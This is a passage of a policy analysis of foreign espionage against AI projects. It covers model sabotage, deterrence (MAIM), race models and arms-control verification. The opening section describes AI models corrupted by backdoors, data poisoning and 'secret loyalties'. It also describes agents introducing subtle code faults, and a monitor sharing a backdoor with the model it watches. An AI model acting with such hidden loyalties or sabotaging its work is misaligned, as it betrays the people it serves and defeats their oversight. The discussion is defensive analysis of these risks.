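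### Corrupting a model instead of a person

If agents do much of the research, a foreign service might try to corrupt the model they run on. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

The simplest form of subversion is a political bias, which evaluators can find fairly easily by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. The most serious form is a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for the attacker on its own initiative and adapts to its situation. Banerjee and Aarne think simple backdoors are already feasible. They think current models lack the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty requires, but that models may soon have them.

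Two analysts rate states as the most likely to attempt such attacks, because states have the motive, the resources and a record of sabotaging other important technologies. They rate insiders as moderately likely, including employees whom a foreign service has recruited. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed than a state, and ordinary criminals can make money more easily in other ways. These ratings are judgements based largely on what states have done to nuclear programmes and industrial equipment. The analysts think states are unlikely to put much effort into sabotaging models at current levels of capability.

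The access an attacker needs depends on the stage of training. Developers first train a model on text that is largely public, so an outsider can plant harmful material in that text without entering the company, but can't control whether it gets past the company's filters or has the intended effect. The later training that shapes the model's behaviour mostly uses private data, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. An insider can also study the filters, which makes success more likely.

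Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models did not need many more, so the harmful share of the data can be tiny. In a hypothetical set of a billion documents, 250 of them malicious, a team that checked 10,000 at random would have a 0.25 per cent chance of seeing any of the malicious ones. Random checks are therefore of little use, and a project also has to record where its data came from, test the finished model and monitor what it does.

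The headcount formula assumes that people decide independently whether to spy, but 30,000 agents running the same model would all share any backdoor in it. If the model had a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt (an invented figure), there would be a 1 per cent chance that all the agents were corrupt and a 99 per cent chance that none were. A monitor built on the same model might be corrupt too, which is a good reason to build it on a different model.

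A corrupted model, however, is a poor substitute for a human source when the goal is to steal secrets. It would still have to get the secrets past the limits on outgoing data, and on an isolated network somebody might have to carry them out. The service also couldn't ask it follow-up questions without a way to reach it. A corrupted model is more promising for sabotage, since agents that write most of a project's code could introduce subtle faults without sending anything out. The service may still need a human source to corrupt the model, but that source might be someone who prepares training data rather than a leading researcher.

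### Which part of the project gets smaller

Automation is more likely to shrink the core team that designs and trains the system than any other part of the project. Even there, the evidence shows only that each researcher can do more, not that any leading laboratory has cut its research team as a result.

The number of people with access may well grow. METR's staff received information about Anthropic's training, computing capacity and unreleased models during their study. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed will have access comparable to its employees'. Such evaluators help outsiders learn how quickly AI is automating its own development, but each is another person a foreign service could approach. The engineers who maintain the agents and the staff who review their logs may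 also see material from many parts of the project. A company that hands work to agents still has to decide to restrict access.

The whole programme may grow as well, since agents need chips and electricity. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. A hidden project of twenty researchers could once have kept most of its chips idle between large training runs. If it relied on thousands of agents, it would need to run many of those chips all the time and hide their power use and heat.

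## How does the possibility of penetration change the contest between states?

A government that leads in AI may hope to use its lead to dominate its rivals, or to slow down and test its systems without falling behind. Either plan depends on how quickly a rival could catch up, and a spy can shorten that time without the leader knowing. If small teams are guarded well enough to keep spies out, the leader's secrets are safer, but its rivals know less about its progress and may assume the worst.

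### A lead of twelve months

Suppose a project has techniques 12 months ahead of a foreign rival's, and the rival has a source on the team (all figures here are invented). The source takes a month to see that a new technique works and pass it on, and the rival's engineers need another three months to use it in their own system. Once the rival has caught up on older techniques, the project's lead is down to four months. If the project worked faster, it might get 18 months ahead of a rival without a source, but it would still be only four months ahead of this one, because each new technique would reach the rival's system after the same delay.

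A rival that steals the leader's techniques still lacks chips. If it is also 12 months behind in computing power, it remains about nine months behind overall at the growth rates given earlier (threefold a year for techniques and fivefold for computing). It can't overtake the leader just by copying.

A delay of four months could be decisive if AI systems begin to design their successors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that it might then be practically impossible for a state to catch up while that process continued. If research went six times as fast, a four-month delay would put the thief behind by what now takes two years of research, unless AI also shortened the three months its engineers needed.

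Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less worried about one state gaining a decisive lead, partly because they think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote.

The leader usually won't know whether its rival has a source. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it does, the average lead in techniques is eight months, halfway between four months with a source and 12 without. Extending the 12-month lead to 18 raises the average to 11, so six months of extra progress adds only three to the average. A six-month pause for safety tests is shorter than the eight-month average lead, but it would leave the leader two months behind if the rival had a source and six months ahead if it didn't.

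### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will not let a rival win such a race. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Their argument has four steps:

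1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to overpower every other state, including nuclear powers.
2. A rival that saw this coming would rather sabotage the project than wait.
3. Sabotage is feasible, because leading AI projects need huge data centres and fragile supply chains.
4. Each state, expecting sabotage, holds back from a bid for dominance.

The attacks form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, broader hostilities. Some of these depend on penetration much more than others.

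| What the rival state has to do | Does it need penetration? |
|---|---|
| Find the project | usually not, if the data centre is large |
| Judge how close it is to superintelligence | almost certainly |
| Sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting its training data | usually |
| Cut off its electricity | no, if it can attack the power company instead |
| Bomb the data centre | no, it only needs the location |
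| Find out how much progress the attack destroyed | probably |

A small team that no spy could enter would still be vulnerable to an attack on its data centre, though a rival would find it hard to know when to attack.

Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the value that victory must have before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

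*V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and *I* is the cost of acting. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100 (invented figures), victory must be worth 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, but 10,000 when the chance is one in 100. Credible retaliation therefore makes a first strike very unattractive. The paper argues that deterrence fails in an AI race because the loser would be too weak to retaliate.

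*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers this kind of objection by pointing out that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, since states would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded. But this makes good intelligence even more important, because a state that relies on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes, whereas a nuclear power can wait for an attack and then respond.

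### Bad warnings, hidden sites and escalation

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips, concludes that China is surging ahead, and prepares to sabotage what is actually a national cloud computing service. The United States could also miss a new model design that needed few extra chips.

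A source on the team would greatly reduce false alarms. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance in a given year. Satellite images and chip purchases raise an alarm in 80 per cent of years with a bid, but also in 10 per cent of years without one. Only 14 per cent of alarms would then be correct. If a source cut the false alarms to 1 per cent of years without a bid, 62 per cent of alarms would be correct. More than a third would still be false, so even a well-informed government might hesitate to bomb a data centre.

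*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that the proposed remedy is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to demand inspections by threatening sabotage. But a state making that threat has to name some forbidden activity, and if it can't see whether its rival is doing it, it needs the inspections first. Abecassis thinks the state might have to threaten something else the rival values, which would be much more like blackmail.

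Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They would draw the line at fully automated AI research, which, according to most projections, would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They think precise lines are helpful but not essential, because states can deter each other despite some ambiguity and clarify their positions through talks. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but a government that plans to act on warnings needs more reliable ones than a government that doesn't.

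Another objection is that a state could bury its data centres, spread its computing across many sites, or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that the effort would slow the project. Their reply is strong for projects with 100,000 chips or more, which are hard to hide, but it will weaken if better techniques reduce the number of chips needed.

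Sabotage may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, which he acknowledges are a limited sample, America and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. A delay might still be enough for a rival that was also stealing the project's techniques. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing weights is a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states.

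The most dangerous possibility is that sabotage starts a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raises a different objection, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop an AI project because giving it up is about as bad as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods.

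The record of ordinary spying is more reassuring. The Strategist's *Not so risky after all* (2025) summarises a study of 174 intelligence operations that came to light between 1985 and 2020. Only ten did major damage to relations between the two countries and another 16 did moderate damage, while the remaining 85 per cent had minor effects or none. Violence and material damage made the consequences worse. A state could therefore probably withstand the diplomatic consequences if a rival caught its source in an AI project, but it should expect a harsher response if it wrecked a data centre. The victim may also be unable to tell whether a spy was there to gather information or to commit sabotage.

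### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that spying can intensify a race, even though a government that knows its rival is far behind has less reason to rush. In the paper's model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

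A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that is best for it, given the others' choices. The last two columns of the table show the results of the model's formulas for races between two teams.

| What the teams know | Winner's level of safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 | Risk of disaster if *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1 |
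|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *µ* ÷ *en* | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | the winner's margin in capability ÷ *e* | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both races, but a spy can't make a team ignorant of its own abilities, so the effect of spying is closer to the difference between the second and third rows. Spying raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent in the more hostile race and lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent in the other. A leader cuts its safety precautions if it discovers a close competitor, but can take more if it discovers that it is comfortably ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much capability matters compared with taking risks.

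Theft, which Armstrong and colleagues did not include in their model, would make the race more dangerous. If *e* is 1 and the leader's margin is 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If the second team steals enough to cut the margin to 0.2 and both teams know it, the risk rises to 80 per cent. A leader that didn't know about the theft would be as careful as before, but might lose to a less careful rival.

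The model is too simple to predict the risk in a real race, because governments do not choose safety on a single scale and can talk to each other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so information that is dangerous during a race could also help end it.

### Spying as a way to check promises

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show how spying can support an agreement without any inspections. In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the agreement can work if

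[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that spies detect the attempt if it doesn't succeed. *S* is the value the agreement creates, *G* is what the cheating state would gain from its new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose, because it forfeits its reward if spies catch it or if the new weapons appear.

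Suppose that *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2 (invented figures). The agreement can work if spies catch at least a third of secret attempts. If *G* is 200, they must catch 89 per cent. If *G* is above 220, even catching every attempt is not enough. States that expected superintelligence to bring world domination would put *G* very high, so spying is much better suited to supporting agreements about modest advantages.

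The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because Coe and Vaynman assume that spies sometimes miss cheating but never falsely report it. A source who exaggerates could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping.

History gives their argument some support. The most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only large warships, which spies could count reliably. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on large data centres, which is far easier to check from outside than a promise that a team of twenty will not study a particular technique. Abecassis likewise prefers early limits on chip production and concentrated computing power, although these would delay some of AI's benefits.

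### Secrecy against verification

The measures that keep spies out of an AI project also hide whether its government is keeping its promises. Inspectors could check, but their visits might reveal the secrets those measures protect. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare.

In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its programmes, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Fear of spying by inspectors was reasonable more generally. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, American and Soviet arms inspection teams routinely included intelligence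 staff, and both sides quietly accepted it.

For AI, how severe the trade-off is depends on what the inspectors check. Counting chips reveals little about how a model works, and a power meter can detect training without revealing the techniques used. But an inspector who reads the training code to see what a project is trying to build might leave knowing its best idea.

The same trade-off creates a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and rejects transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a rival might do both only to prevent theft, just as Iraq resisted inspectors for reasons other than hidden weapons. If it left the project open enough for a leading state to watch, that state could probably copy the work too.

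Better tools might ease the tension. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a project and keep its secrets. Nuclear disarmament researchers have worked on a similar idea, a "zero-knowledge proof" that shows two objects, such as warheads, are the same without revealing their design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes using hardware to help guarantee, for example, that a state's AI work will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

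Both sides would have to trust such tools. The inspected state would worry that the tools were collecting more than they reported, and the other state would worry that somebody had tampered with them. AI Frontiers adds that the tools may not be ready by the time AI development makes them necessary.

### Planning for spies who sometimes succeed

A government may reasonably expect foreign services to penetrate even a small AI team quite often, but not every time or for as long as they want. It should then assume it has already lost part of its lead when it decides how fast to race. Its rival still can't abandon its own research and rely on theft, because its source in the team might be caught just before the most important discovery.

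Threats against large data centres remain credible when spying is unreliable, but a plan to wait until the last safe moment and then strike does not, because nobody could be confident of recognising that moment. Agreements that limit data centres can still work, because satellites and purchase records can make up for a missing source. Agreements about a small team's research would need inspectors or tools that both sides trusted.

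Some strategists would prefer not to depend on such good information. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads in AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war. Resilience is useful whether or not a government has a well-placed spy, but it would help much less if a rival's AI became so powerful that no defence could withstand it. That possibility is also what makes sabotage tempting.
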